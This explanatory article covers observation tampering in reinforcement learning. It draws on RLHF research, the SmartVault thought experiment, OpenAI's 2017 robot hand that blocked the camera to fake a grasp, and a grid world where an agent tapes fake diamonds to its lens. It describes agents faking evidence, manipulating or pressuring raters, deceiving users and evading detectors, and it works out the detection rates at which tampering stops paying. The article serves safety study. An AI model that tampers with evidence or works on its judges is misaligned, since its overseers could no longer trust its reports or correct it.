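# Observation tampering when a modeled human judges an agent's evidence

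## An agent, its evidence and a modeled human judge

Observation tampering is a way for an AI agent to earn a good rating without doing good work. The agent interferes with the evidence its judge sees, such as a camera image or a test log, so that it no longer reflects what happened in the way the designers intended. The topic comes from research on AI safety, particularly on reinforcement learning, a training method in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and shifts toward the actions that earned more. An agent here is any system that takes a series of actions toward a goal, such as a program that plays a video game, a simulated robot, or a language model that edits code or books flights.

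In a video game, the reward can be the score. Most useful work has no score, so developers ask people to rate it, and training then strengthens whatever raises the ratings, including manipulation of the raters. Researchers have therefore proposed judges that the agent cannot manipulate, either a learned model of a human or a person whom the developers keep apart from the agent. Both kinds of judge still rely on evidence, which the agent may be able to falsify.

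### Training on human ratings

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) developed the version of the method that later work has built on. Its training ran three processes in parallel. The agent acted in a simulated environment and adjusted its behavior to raise a predicted reward. The software cut pairs of one- to two-second clips from that behavior and showed them to a person, who marked the better clip, called a tie or declined to compare them. A neural network, the reward model, learned to predict those choices and supplied the agent's predicted reward.

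The reward model gives each moment of a clip a number, $\hat r(o,a)$, which depends on the observation $o$ and the action $a$ at that moment. To predict which of two clips, $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$, the person will prefer, it adds up the numbers in each clip and compares the totals:

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp\sum \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)+\exp\sum \hat r(o^2_t,a^2_t)}$$

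If the first clip's total is higher by 1, the predicted chance that the person prefers it is about 73 percent; a lead of 2 makes it about 88 percent. Fitting the model means choosing $\hat r$ so that these predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a rater answers at random one time in ten, since people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is clearly better. The person chooses based on a short movie, and the model's totals are computed from observations and actions, so neither the choice nor the totals reflect anything that happened outside the observations.

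An agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for a person to rate in full, so a reward model was placed between the person and the agent. People then had to comment on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions. The main example in OpenAI's blog post on the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), is a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons. These took a human evaluator less than an hour, while the agent went through about 70 hours of simulated experience.

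Developers of language models use the same method and call it reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater compares two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to a prompt $x$. The predicted chance that the rater prefers $y_1$ is the logistic function of $r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives as the standard form. This is the formula above with one score for each whole answer.

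### Live, modeled and held-out judges

A live rater interacts with the agent while it learns from their ratings. This is a weakness because the agent's actions can affect the rater as well as the task. The agent might flatter the rater, tire them with long, intricate output until they approve it, or pressure them for a good rating. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses the term feedback tampering for this kind of influence on the feedback that trains a reward function. Its closest present-day example is a hypothesis, which the paper does not claim is true, that social media algorithms already manipulate their users' emotions to get more likes.

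In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2 percent of the users were open to such tactics, the models learned to pick out those users and behaved properly with everyone else, which makes the behavior hard to spot in a sample of conversations. Because the users were simulated, the study shows what this kind of training signal rewards but doesn't measure how often real people would be manipulated.

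One remedy is to collect human ratings first, fit a reward model to them and freeze it, so that no person has to judge the agent during training. The survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls training on ratings collected beforehand offline RLHF, and training in which new ratings come in along the way online RLHF. A frozen model's scoring doesn't vary with mood or fatigue, and nothing the agent does in the world changes it. For agents that plan ahead, Everitt and colleagues describe a related rule, current-RF optimization ("RF" stands for reward function), in which the agent scores every future it considers with its current reward function, so it gains no score by planning to rewrite the function later.

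The other remedy keeps a human judge but uses someone who has never encountered the agent or its earlier work and who sees only the evidence for the current case. This prevents the agent from influencing the judge beforehand, but not through the evidence itself, since the agent can still write a report that flatters whoever reads it.

A frozen judge becomes unreliable as the agent improves, because the agent gets into situations that the judge's training data never covered. In one comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model only on ratings of clips from the start of training, and the agents did badly. One such agent, playing Pong, learned to avoid losing points without ever trying to win any, and played endless, identical volleys. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still lists the need for ratings of the trained model's own output among the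 main difficulties with preference data. Developers who have people rate the new output get a better model of human judgment, but they also let the agent influence the judge again, which freezing had prevented.

A frozen model also copies its raters' weaknesses. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this by separately measuring whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves it, and how much reward it earns in training. For programming tasks, the reward was designed to imitate a hurried reviewer. People in a pilot study had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest of its problem's tests, which averaged 34 per problem. After training, human evaluators with ten minutes per program approved the output 14.3 percentage points more often, while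 correctness barely improved.

Those numbers are in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and attributed a large part of the findings to major bugs that made the training unrealistic and prone to reward hacking (raising the reward without doing the task). They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claim. In a LessWrong post of the same title, they add that they do not question the general point that training on human feedback creates incentives to mislead. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how large the effect is under ordinary training, though the distinction between the three scores is sound and useful.

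### Outcome, evidence and verdict

The outcome is the part of what actually happened in the world that the designers care about. The evidence is everything the judge sees about the outcome. The verdict is the judge's score, and it is the only one of the three that training raises directly.

Anthropic's guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, describes a flight-booking agent that ends its session by announcing a successful booking. The tester checks whether the airline's database contains a reservation, and the guide calls that final state of the database the "outcome". For the traveler, the outcome is a seat on the plane, and the database entry is only evidence of it, though much better evidence than the agent's announcement.

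Judges of agents work from several kinds of evidence, and the agent's hand in them varies a good deal.

| Evidence | Where it comes from | Does the agent write it? |
|---|---|---|
| Final report or message | The agent | Yes |
| Reasoning and explanations in the transcript | The agent | Yes |
| Log of tool calls | The software that runs the agent | No, but each entry records a call the agent chose to make |
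| Test results | A test program | No, unless the agent wrote or edited the tests |
| Screenshots and web pages | The browser or operating system | No, but its clicks and files determine what they show |
| Database and file contents | The environment | Often, since changing them is part of the task |
| Camera images and sensor readings | Instruments | No, but it may be able to cover, move or disconnect the instruments |
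| An inspector's report | A person | No, as long as the inspector can work freely |

An agent needs only a false sentence to falsify the first two, which is one reason careful testers look past them. Anthropic's guide describes WebArena, a set of browser tasks that checks the underlying system to see whether the agent really placed an order, because a confirmation page can appear without one. The guide sorts judges into program code, language models and people, and recommends calibrating the language models against human experts. A language model calibrated this way is also a modeled human judge, even if nobody trains an agent on its scores.

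### The SmartVault

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organization, devised a thought experiment in which an agent has a modeled judge, no live rater to work on, and still a way to cheat. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a building called the SmartVault that protects a diamond. It is full of sensors and of actuators, devices that can move or lock things. The owners can watch the room through a camera, but they don't know how to work the actuators well enough to stop a clever thief, so they leave that to an AI system, which chooses its actions in three steps:

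1. A model called the predictor takes the camera images so far, together with a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the system carries out those actions.
2. A second model scores the forecast. People have looked at predicted images and judged them, and this model has learned to predict their judgments.
3. A search goes through many action sequences, and the system carries out the one whose forecast scores best.

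Many plans are far too complicated for the people to follow, but they can still judge them, because anyone can tell whether a picture shows a diamond on its pedestal. Christiano, Cotra and Xu note that this procedure is what Everitt and colleagues call current-RF optimization, so the vault already uses one of the recommended solutions.

Suppose the search finds three plans. The first is the one the owners want, the second replaces the diamond with a fake, and the third tampers with the camera. Christiano, Cotra and Xu mention the last two as things the search might find. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a follow-up to a contest for solutions, gives a concrete example of camera tampering, in which a robber puts a screen in front of the camera to show it a movie of the room with the diamond in it. The vault's own machinery could in principle do the same.

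| Plan | Outcome | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard the diamond | The diamond is on the pedestal | An image of a diamond on the pedestal | High |
| Swap it for a fake | The diamond is gone and a copy stands in its place | The same image | The same |
| Put a picture before the lens | The diamond is gone and the pedestal is empty | The same image | The same |

The modeled judge made no mistake here, since it gave three identical images identical scores, as the people it imitates would have done. The search can also choose a bad plan even if nothing in it favors theft. Suppose the judge gives 1 to an image with a diamond and 0 to one without. The predictor puts the chance of a diamond image at 90 percent for the guarding plan, because a skilled thief might get through, and at 99 percent for the screen, which works whatever the thief does. The expected scores are 0.90 and 0.99,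 so the search picks the screen.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu think it is sensible to install more cameras, have them watch one another, or send somebody to look, but they don't want to rely on these measures. Whether such measures work against a sufficiently sophisticated system is an empirical question that nobody can settle in advance, and they dislike the idea of adding sensor after sensor to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI. They treat a human inspector as one more sensor. In the worst case they consider, the system incapacitates the inspector and writes the inspection report itself. They would rather use a reporter, another model that would draw on the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

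*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes its SmartVault example as a simplified caricature. The example assumes that the predictor correctly forecasts what the camera will show after the tampering, and that the search is broad enough to find a plan that involves tampering. A weaker system would never find the plan of putting a screen in front of the camera, or would place the screen so clumsily that people would notice it in the video. The argument applies to systems with both abilities, whose plans would also be the hardest for people to check by other means.

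### The robot hand of 2017

A real case preceded the thought experiment and required little of either ability. In its June 2017 blog post, OpenAI described a robot that was learning to grasp an object from human comparisons of video clips. The robot instead put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The outcome was an untouched object, but the video evidence looked like a grasp and the verdict was favorable.

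This is an old, minor example, and OpenAI showed a single animation without saying how often the behavior occurred. Nothing in the account suggests that the agent had any notion of a camera or a rater. More likely, some early movements happened to look like grasping from that angle, the raters preferred those clips, and training reinforced the movements. The raters were live, but the hand did not win their approval by flattering them or wearing them down, and a held-out person who watched the same clips would presumably have made the same mistake.

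OpenAI responded by improving what the raters saw. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene as a depth cue, which let the raters tell whether the hand was in front of an object or around it. OpenAI claimed only to have dealt with "this particular problem."

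## Why a judge beyond the agent's influence can still be misled

OpenAI discovered its robot hand's cheating by watching the videos. A designer can look for such problems beforehand by drawing everything an agent can affect and tracing how each effect reaches the reward. Everitt and colleagues do this with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of an agent's decisions, its reward, and the causes and effects between them. These diagrams show what a designer gains by putting the judge out of the agent's reach, and how the agent could still mislead the judge.

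### Reading a causal influence diagram

Square nodes stand for the agent's decisions, diamond-shaped nodes for the rewards it tries to maximize, and round nodes for everything else in the model, such as the state of a room. A solid arrow means one thing can causally affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision means only that, when the agent decides, it has the information in the node the arrow comes from. No chain of arrows may lead back to its starting point. The diagram doesn't show the sizes or probabilities of effects. A separate rule for each node gives the probabilities of its possible values, depending on the nodes that point into it.

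An agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its reward. In the diagram, this means that influencing a variable X can be an instrumental goal only if X lies on a directed path from one of the agent's decisions to its reward. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) defines a directed path as a chain of arrows that all point the same way, so A → B → C is a directed path but A ← B → C is not. In its example, the season affects both how long a farmer runs the lawn sprinkler and how much it rains. Farmers water in the dry season, so a running sprinkler tends to go with less rain, but turning on the sprinkler doesn't stop the rain because no directed path leads from the sprinkler to the rain.

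Everitt and colleagues add a rule that if something affects the reward only through the agent's own later decisions, the agent can have a reason to influence it, but only to make it more informative. For example, a person might switch on a lamp before looking for their keys. The light doesn't move the keys and helps only by informing the search.

If no directed path runs through X, the agent has nothing to gain by influencing X. If there is such a path, the agent may or may not have something to gain, because an arrow means that one thing can depend on another, not that it does. For example, if a judge approves everything, the diagram still has an arrow from evidence to verdict, but the agent gains nothing by faking the evidence. Everitt and colleagues state explicitly that a diagram can establish the absence of an instrumental goal but never its presence.

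The conclusion that an agent can't influence its judge is only as reliable as the causal graph behind it. A missing arrow is an assumption about the world, and Kaddour and colleagues warn that causal assumptions are often untestable with the data at hand. They redraw the sprinkler graph so that the slippery pavement points to the rain, and the new version fits the same statistics equally well. A designer who leaves out the arrow from the agent to its judge is making a claim about passwords, file permissions and who talks to whom, and has to check those directly.

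### Three routes to a good verdict

Six nodes are enough to model the vault and most other cases in which a judge rates an agent on evidence. The agent's action is the decision and the verdict is the reward. Between them are the outcome, the evidence, the observation function (the rule by which the outcome produces the evidence) and the judge's dispositions (whatever in the judge determines how it will rate a given piece of evidence). A person's dispositions include standards, mood and opinions about the agent, while a learned model's are its weights.

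Everitt and colleagues write the observation function as

$$O_t = O(S_t;\Theta^{O}_t)$$

where $S_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, $O_t$ is the observation it gives rise to, and the parameter $\Theta^{O}_t$ describes how the features that matter for the task show up in that observation. A clean lens and a lens with a photograph over it correspond to two values of $\Theta^{O}_t$. Some changes in this parameter are harmless, and drawing the line between those and tampering takes some care.

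With a live human rater, three directed paths lead from the action to the verdict:

$$\text{action} \to \text{outcome} \to \text{evidence} \to \text{verdict}$$

$$\text{action} \to \text{observation function} \to \text{evidence} \to \text{verdict}$$

$$\text{action} \to \text{judge's dispositions} \to \text{verdict}$$

The designers want the agent to win approval through the outcome, by guarding the diamond so that the camera shows a diamond and the judge approves. Winning approval by influencing the observation function is observation tampering. The agent can also influence the judge's dispositions, through flattery, exhaustion or threats.

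Looking at the evidence can also change a person's dispositions, so the diagram for a human judge needs an arrow from evidence to dispositions. For a held-out human, this arrow stays, but the direct arrow from action to dispositions disappears. A frozen model has neither arrow.

### When the judge changes over time

When developers update a frozen model to keep up with the agent, the agent's actions can again influence the judge in every later verdict. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid puzzle in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area by walking into them. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks. It corrects itself if the agent passes the square where the user stands. Two other squares are switches. Stepping on one flips the reward for rocks between −1 and +1, and stepping on the other does the same for diamonds.

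What the best possible agent does in this puzzle depends on which reward function it uses to score its plans:

| How the agent scores a plan | What it does |
|---|---|
| By whatever reward it will receive | Flips the switches until both prices are +1, then collects rocks and diamonds alike |
| By today's reward function, allowing for the fact that its later choices will follow a later function | Keeps away from the user and the switches, and gathers rocks |
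| By today's reward function, as if its later choices would follow it too | Neither avoids the user nor touches the switches, and ends up gathering diamonds |
| By the function the user would have supplied if the agent had behaved harmlessly | Gathers diamonds |

The two middle rows are both forms of current-RF optimization, but they give the agent different incentives, so "score with the present judge" is an incomplete instruction. An agent that foresees its own change of objective has a reason to protect the present judge from correction, even if that judge is wrong. An agent that ignores the coming change has no such reason, provided that the reward function doesn't directly affect the rest of the world and that its scores for states of the world don't depend on future versions of itself.

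The agent in the last row has what Everitt and colleagues call a counterfactual reward function. Its diagram is a twin network, in which most nodes have one copy for what actually happens and another for what would have happened if the agent had followed a fixed policy that the designers chose to be safe. In the grid puzzle, the safe policy walks to the user and stays there. The agent works out that the user would then have asked for diamonds, and collects them in the actual world. The judge from the imagined copy rates the states in the real one.

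In this diagram, every directed path from the user's actual feedback to the reward passes through the agent's own actions. By the rule about information, the agent's only reason to influence that feedback is to learn more about what the unmanipulated user would have wanted. Everitt and colleagues make this claim formally, assuming that the feedback is private to the agent, doesn't affect how the world develops, and doesn't itself count in the score.

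This protection is weaker than it sounds. An agent with a reason to learn can seek information by unpleasant means, and Everitt and colleagues mention forceful interrogation. It may also disregard a real correction from its user if the user would not have made that correction under the safe policy. The agent also has to predict what the user would have done, which requires the user to respond the same way in both copies of the world. This prediction can take a lot of computation.

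Christiano and colleagues make a similar separation in their report on the SmartVault, in an appendix about AI systems that look after people's interests over long periods. An AI might find it much easier to manipulate people into being delighted with a result than to get them a good one. To address this, they propose decoupling the human who evaluates a possible world from the humans who live in it. If someone in one possible future rates a different one, making the people in the rated future easy to please does not raise its rating. They describe the idea as a special case of Everitt's earlier proposal, decoupled reinforcement learning, and acknowledge serious complications, including that the evaluator's preferences may differ from those of everyone in the world under evaluation.

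In this scheme, the outside evaluator learns about the other future by asking the AI what it predicts will happen there, just as the vault's owners would look at a predicted video and question the system about it. The decoupling therefore depends on the AI answering honestly, and the appendix relies on the rest of the report to find a way to get honest answers.

### Why the same trick does not work on the evidence

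An agent cannot influence a frozen model, a counterfactual judge or an evaluator from another possible future. But all three still rate evidence about what the agent really did, so the agent can still affect their ratings through the observation function.

| Judge | Can the agent change the judge? | Can the agent change how the evidence reflects the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Live rater | Yes, by contact and through the evidence | Yes |
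| Held-out human | Only through the evidence | Yes |
| Frozen model | No | Yes |
| Counterfactual judge | No | Yes |
| Evaluator from another possible future | No | Yes, if the agent also supplies the description |

Readers can miss this in the analysis of the counterfactual judge, because Everitt and colleagues assume there that the reward function has direct access to the state of the world. They drop that assumption when they analyze the reward function's input.

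A designer can take the judge's standards from an imagined world in which the agent acted differently, because a good judge's standards don't need to depend on what the agent did. The same approach doesn't work for the evidence. To be useful for training, the verdict has to depend on what the agent did, and it does so through the evidence. The agent couldn't fake pictures from a world where it behaved differently, but those pictures would also reveal nothing about its work.

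*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) calls for architectures in which agents do not control their reward signals and cannot gain control of them. The paper discusses wireheading, which means manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing what the reward is meant to encourage. A frozen judge only partly meets the paper's requirement, because the agent cannot control the scoring but has some control over what gets scored, and therefore over the reward signal.

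The sprinkler example also explains why the frozen judge goes wrong even though it doesn't change. Kaddour and colleagues distinguish between seeing that the sprinkler is on and turning it on by hand. A farmer who sees it running can infer something about the season, because the season normally governs its use, but a farmer who has just switched it on can infer nothing about the season, because the season didn't cause it to run. Kaddour and colleagues write the two quantities as $p(s \mid d)$ and $p(s \mid \mathrm{do}(d))$, where "do" marks a deliberate intervention.

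The people who rated images for the vault were like the farmer who sees the sprinkler running. An image of a diamond was good evidence of a diamond because the room had produced the image. A system that puts a photograph over the lens is like someone turning on the tap by hand. When the people gave their ratings, the probability of a diamond given such an image may have been close to 1. Once the system has *made* the image, the probability is just the chance that an unguarded diamond is still there in the morning. The judge still applies a rule that was correct for the images it learned from.

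### The vault with numbers

Suppose the vault can do one of three things tonight. It can guard the diamond, which succeeds 80 percent of the time, and when it fails the camera shows an empty pedestal. It can put a picture over the lens and leave the diamond unguarded. Or it can pressure whoever will rate the night's images, which also leaves the diamond unguarded. An unguarded diamond survives 30 percent of the time. These figures and the approval rates below are invented.

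| Plan | Diamond safe | A live rater approves | A frozen model approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard the diamond | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Put a picture over the lens | 30% | 99% | 99% |
| Pressure the rater | 30% | 95% | 30% |

The agent can't pressure the frozen model, which approves the 30 percent of images in which it finds a diamond. But a picture placed over the lens fools both judges equally well, failing only in the 1 percent of cases where the photograph is crooked.

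Freezing the judge helps a lot if the vault has no way to cover the lens. A system that picks the most approved plan would pressure a live rater and keep the diamond 30 percent of the time. With the frozen model, it would guard the diamond and keep it 80 percent of the time. If it can put a picture over the lens, it would do so under either judge, and the diamond would survive 30 percent of the time. The frozen judge therefore helps only if the evidence is hard to fake. A counterfactual judge would give the same results as the frozen model.

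The SmartVault planner belongs in the frozen column because it is an instance of current-RF optimization. Current-RF optimization deals with agents that would rewrite their reward function or influence the people who train them. It doesn't stop the planner from putting a picture over the camera lens, because that involves neither.

A judge that sometimes notices the picture changes the calculation. Let $d$ be the chance that the judge detects it, and suppose that a detected picture always gets rejected. The picture's approval rate is then $0.99(1-d)$, and guarding comes out ahead when

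$$0.99(1-d) < 0.80, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad d > 1-\frac{0.80}{0.99}\approx 0.19.$$

Catching about one faked picture in five would be enough, but only if guarding is fairly easy. If the thieves are so good that guarding succeeds only 20 percent of the time, the detector has to catch $1-0.20/0.99$, or about 80 percent, of the faked pictures. The harder the honest task, the better the detector has to be, and people tend to give the hardest tasks to the most capable systems.

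False alarms raise the required detection rate further. If the detector also rejects one in ten of the images that honest guarding produces, the approval rate for guarding falls from 80 to 72 percent, and the judge has to catch 27 percent of the pictures. Penalizing detected tampering lowers the required rate. If approval counts as 1, ordinary disapproval as 0 and detected tampering as −1, the picture has an expected score of $0.99(1-d)-d$. Leaving false alarms aside, guarding then scores higher once the detection rate passes roughly 10 percent in the easy case and 40 percent in the hard one.

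These thresholds apply to the picture the system actually uses, and a search through many plans will pick the one most likely to be approved. A judge might catch a hundred ways of covering the lens 60 percent of the time on average, far above the 19 percent it needs. But if one of the hundred gets past the judge 95 percent of the time, its approval rate is about 94 percent, and the search will settle on it. A frozen model is at a disadvantage here because a picture that fools it once will fool it every time, whereas a team of people might grow suspicious of the same flawless image night after night.

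### Fake diamonds taped to the lens

Everitt and colleagues build the same situation into their grid world. In this version the agent sees only four squares, above and to the right of it, and its reward depends on the number of diamonds in its latest observation of the goal area. Each visit to one special square adds a fake diamond to a square in the agent's field of view, and each visit to another adds a fake rock. The fakes move with the agent, and Everitt and colleagues suggest thinking of them as little pictures that the agent tapes to part of its camera lens. An attempt to add a fifth fake removes them all.

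The grid contains one real diamond, and the lens has room for four fake ones. The agent gets the most reward by visiting the fake-diamond square until its view is full of diamonds and then walking over to look at the goal area, so it never has to push anything.

The paper's sixth claim generalizes from this that a standard reinforcement learning agent *may* have an instrumental goal to tamper with the input to its reward function. The claim is limited to "may" because the diagrams can rule out such a goal but can't prove that an agent has one. The grid world adds a case in which tampering does earn the most reward. That result is a calculation of the best possible behavior. Nobody trained an agent to see whether it would learn to tamper, and the puzzle's designers put the tape within easy reach.

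If the agent in this puzzle cheats by filling the lens with pictures, it also obscures its own view, because it uses the same lens as the reward function. Everitt and colleagues point out that sharing an observation restrains tampering somewhat, since the agent may need the information. When the agent and the reward function have separate observations, that restraint goes away and the net incentive to tamper gets stronger.

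Separating a judge from the agent, which is meant to protect the judge, can make the judge easier to deceive. Suppose a coding agent reads the real files and error messages while its judge reads a summary. The agent can falsify the summary without affecting its own view. If the judge relied on the same files the agent needs for its next task, falsifying them would also make the agent's own work harder. That restraint lasts only as long as the agent needs an accurate view. For example, once the vault has covered the lens and approval is nearly certain, it no longer needs to see the pedestal.

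### Does a trained agent take the best route?

The vault's search will select any trick that scores better than honest work. For agents in general, the argument also requires that the verdict depend on evidence that can fail to match the outcome, that the agent be able to cause such a mismatch, that doing so score better than honest work, and that the verdict influence the agent's behavior strongly enough for it to use the opportunity.

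In some tasks, the judge can inspect the outcome itself. If the designers want only a valid mathematical proof, a checker can read the proof directly. But if they want a diamond, a working airline reservation or safe software, the judge has only evidence of the outcome, and that evidence can be misleading.

Designers can also take away the agent's ability to tamper by bolting down the camera, storing the tests where the agent has no write access, and running the judge on a separate machine. Everitt and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the agents of the time mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering. They don't expect isolation or encryption to work indefinitely, since a sufficiently capable agent may get around most defenses. Such defenses could still be the most cost-effective measure for a given system today. As long as they hold, they remove the arrow from action to observation function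 as thoroughly as any change to the training method would.

Whether tampering earns a higher score than honest work depends on numbers like those for the vault. An agent that already gets nearly full marks for honest work has little to gain from tampering. An agent has more to gain when honest work often fails, or when the judge can't distinguish a mediocre result from an excellent fake.

The requirement that the agent's behavior follow the verdict is the most disputed of the four. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* objects to the assumption that reinforcement learning produces agents that want reward. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. In the vault, such an agent would prefer an approved image of a missing diamond to a safe diamond that nobody credits it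 for. Turner thinks that during training, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that the trained agent need not think about reward at all.

Turner's example is a robot that people reward for putting trash in a bin. While it does this, its network is presumably processing trash and bins, so reward strengthens those computations. Suppose the robot later works out that pressing a certain button delivers the reward directly. It has never been rewarded for thinking about the button, so it would have no particular reason to press it. A robot that aims to tidy might even avoid the button, since pressing it would turn it into a robot that no longer tidies. Turner adds that selecting agents for high reward doesn't prove that they pursue reward. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but most people pursue other things.

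This is a good objection to a careless inference, but how far it reaches depends on the kind of agent. In September 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a network's behavior directly, without having it plan with a model of the world. The vault does plan, and it is built to search for the best verdict, so the verdict is its target. The LessWrong question *When is reward ever the optimization target* records that the writer Gwern disputed Turner's claim and held that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The poster asked for proofs or experiments to settle how wide that range is.

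Observation tampering is also less exposed to Turner's objection than button-pressing is. He argues that training for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If agents are rewarded for reaching a goal and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for reaching red objects. In the vault, an image of a diamond always accompanies the frozen judge's approval, but a diamond on the pedestal does so only as long as nobody covers the lens. A network could learn either one as its goal without ever representing reward, and a network that learned the image would have reason to use the photograph. Turner's account therefore leaves open which of the two goals training produces, and his essay gives no reason to assume that it is the diamond.

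He also suggests keeping the reward button away from the agent until the agent can model what pressing it would do. Otherwise, an early, accidental press would be reinforced and lead to more presses. OpenAI's robot hand probably learned its trick in a similar way.

### An agent that learns what its reward is about

A different argument starts with an agent that plans and has to learn its goal from experience. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyzes a formal, idealized agent of this type and finds that it can never separate the reward signal from what the signal refers to. When people send a large reward to indicate that they are satisfied with something in the world, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them. No observation can refute this conclusion, because every reward the agent has received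 fits it.

In an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen imagines a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which correctly measures how good the world is compared with how good it could be. The box is an infallible judge, but the agent still has to receive the number, so somebody points a camera at the box, runs text-recognition software on the image and passes the result to the agent. The agent's experience is equally consistent with two hypotheses, that its reward is the number on the box and that its reward is the number the camera picks up. This camera is between the verdict and the agent, whereas the vault's camera is between the outcome and the judge, but the ambiguity is the same.

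*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), by Cohen and Hutter, compares two models of the world. In one, reward comes from whatever a human operator's keyboard or camera registers. In the other, which is benign, reward reflects how satisfied the operators would be if they saw the agent's actions played out. A pure Bayesian agent, which weighs each model by its probability, would benefit from trying wireheading to find out which model is correct.

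The vault example shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose the agent doesn't know how its judge works and thinks approval is equally likely to track the diamond or the image. Guarding the diamond earns approval 80 percent of the time in either case. Using the picture earns approval 99 percent of the time if approval tracks the image and 30 percent if it tracks the diamond, an average of 64.5 percent. Guarding is therefore better for a single night, and over a hundred nights it would earn about 80 approvals. But suppose the agent uses the picture for ten nights and then keeps whichever plan earns more approval. It would earn about 99 approvals over the hundred nights if approval tracks the image and about 75 if it tracks the diamond. The average is 87, so the experiment is better than always guarding, provided that nobody steps in after the first fake.

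*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* proposes an agent that rates each plan by the worst result that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis predicts. Such an agent rates the picture at 30 percent and guarding at 80, so it never tries the picture. This protection works only while the agent considers the benign hypothesis plausible. The SmartVault planner would have no reason to, because its designers gave it the image-scoring model itself. Its score really does come from the image, so it has no uncertainty to be cautious about.

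Cohen and colleagues qualify their conclusion with "Given a few assumptions", and they analyze an ideal agent that plans in an unknown environment with a goal it has learned. Turner wrote about networks shaped by reinforcement that may never form a hypothesis about reward. The two positions conflict mainly over which description fits the systems people build. A network trained with policy gradients can also learn to plan, and its behavior then depends on what it plans toward, which Turner's argument does not settle.

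*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) used PPO, a standard policy gradient algorithm that Turner's note names, to train agents on a reward modeled on satiation. The total reward had a provable upper bound, and solving the task was the optimal strategy at every setting the experimenters checked. In both tasks, the agents ended their episodes with their simulated needs relieved and the task unsolved.

This result supports Turner in one respect, since the trained agents didn't maximize their reward. But it isn't reassuring about tampering, because they took the shortcut even though it earned less reward. Two tasks with an unusual reward are narrow evidence, and the agents relieved a simulated need, whereas the vault would deceive a judge. Still, the result shows a limit of any incentive diagram. When a design removes an agent's reason to tamper, the guarantee covers only the agent's best strategy,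 which training doesn't always find.

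## What counts as tampering with evidence

An agent can hardly act without affecting how the world appears in the evidence. A robot changes what its camera records when it turns its head, and also when it tapes a photograph over the lens. To prevent or detect tampering, a designer needs a definition that counts taping the photograph over the lens as tampering but not turning the head.

### The intended range of variation

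Anyone who writes a reward function for camera images assumes some relation between the images and the features of the room that matter to the task, such as whether there is a diamond on the pedestal. Everitt and colleagues allow that relation to vary a little. For example, if the agent shares its camera with the reward function, the relation changes whenever the agent looks around. They describe the relation with an observation function, and in their definition the agent tampers with the input when it pushes that function's parameter, $\Theta^{O}_t$, outside the set of values the designers consider acceptable.

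The definition would fail if it referred to the whole state of the room instead of the task-relevant features. A camera with a photograph in front of it still shows what is in front of it, so the relation between image and room is unchanged. The photograph breaks the relation between image and diamond. In a footnote, Everitt and colleagues loosely define this relation by how changing a task-relevant feature beforehand would affect the input. The relation can therefore be tested by removing the diamond just before the camera records. The image changes if the lens is clear and stays the same if a photograph covers it.

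The test can be difficult to run. A reward function is a program that takes a string of bits, so designers can feed it any image and see the score. Everitt and colleagues note that the relation between the room and the image is harder to query because its input is a whole room. To find out how the camera renders an empty vault with the lights off, somebody has to empty the vault and turn off the lights. In practice, designers will know how their judge scores images much better than they know how the room produces them, and they may never have written down the "intended range".

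### Gaming a reward

Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug lets the car appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. This is tampering because the reading no longer depends on where the car is. Now suppose another car is rewarded for arriving quickly and cuts across a playground, a route its designers forgot to penalize. This car has exploited a badly specified reward, but it hasn't tampered with the evidence, because its GPS reading accurately shows that it has arrived.

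The designers can stop one car from taking the playground shortcut by changing what they reward, but a more careful rule about positions won't help the other car while the position it uses is wrong.

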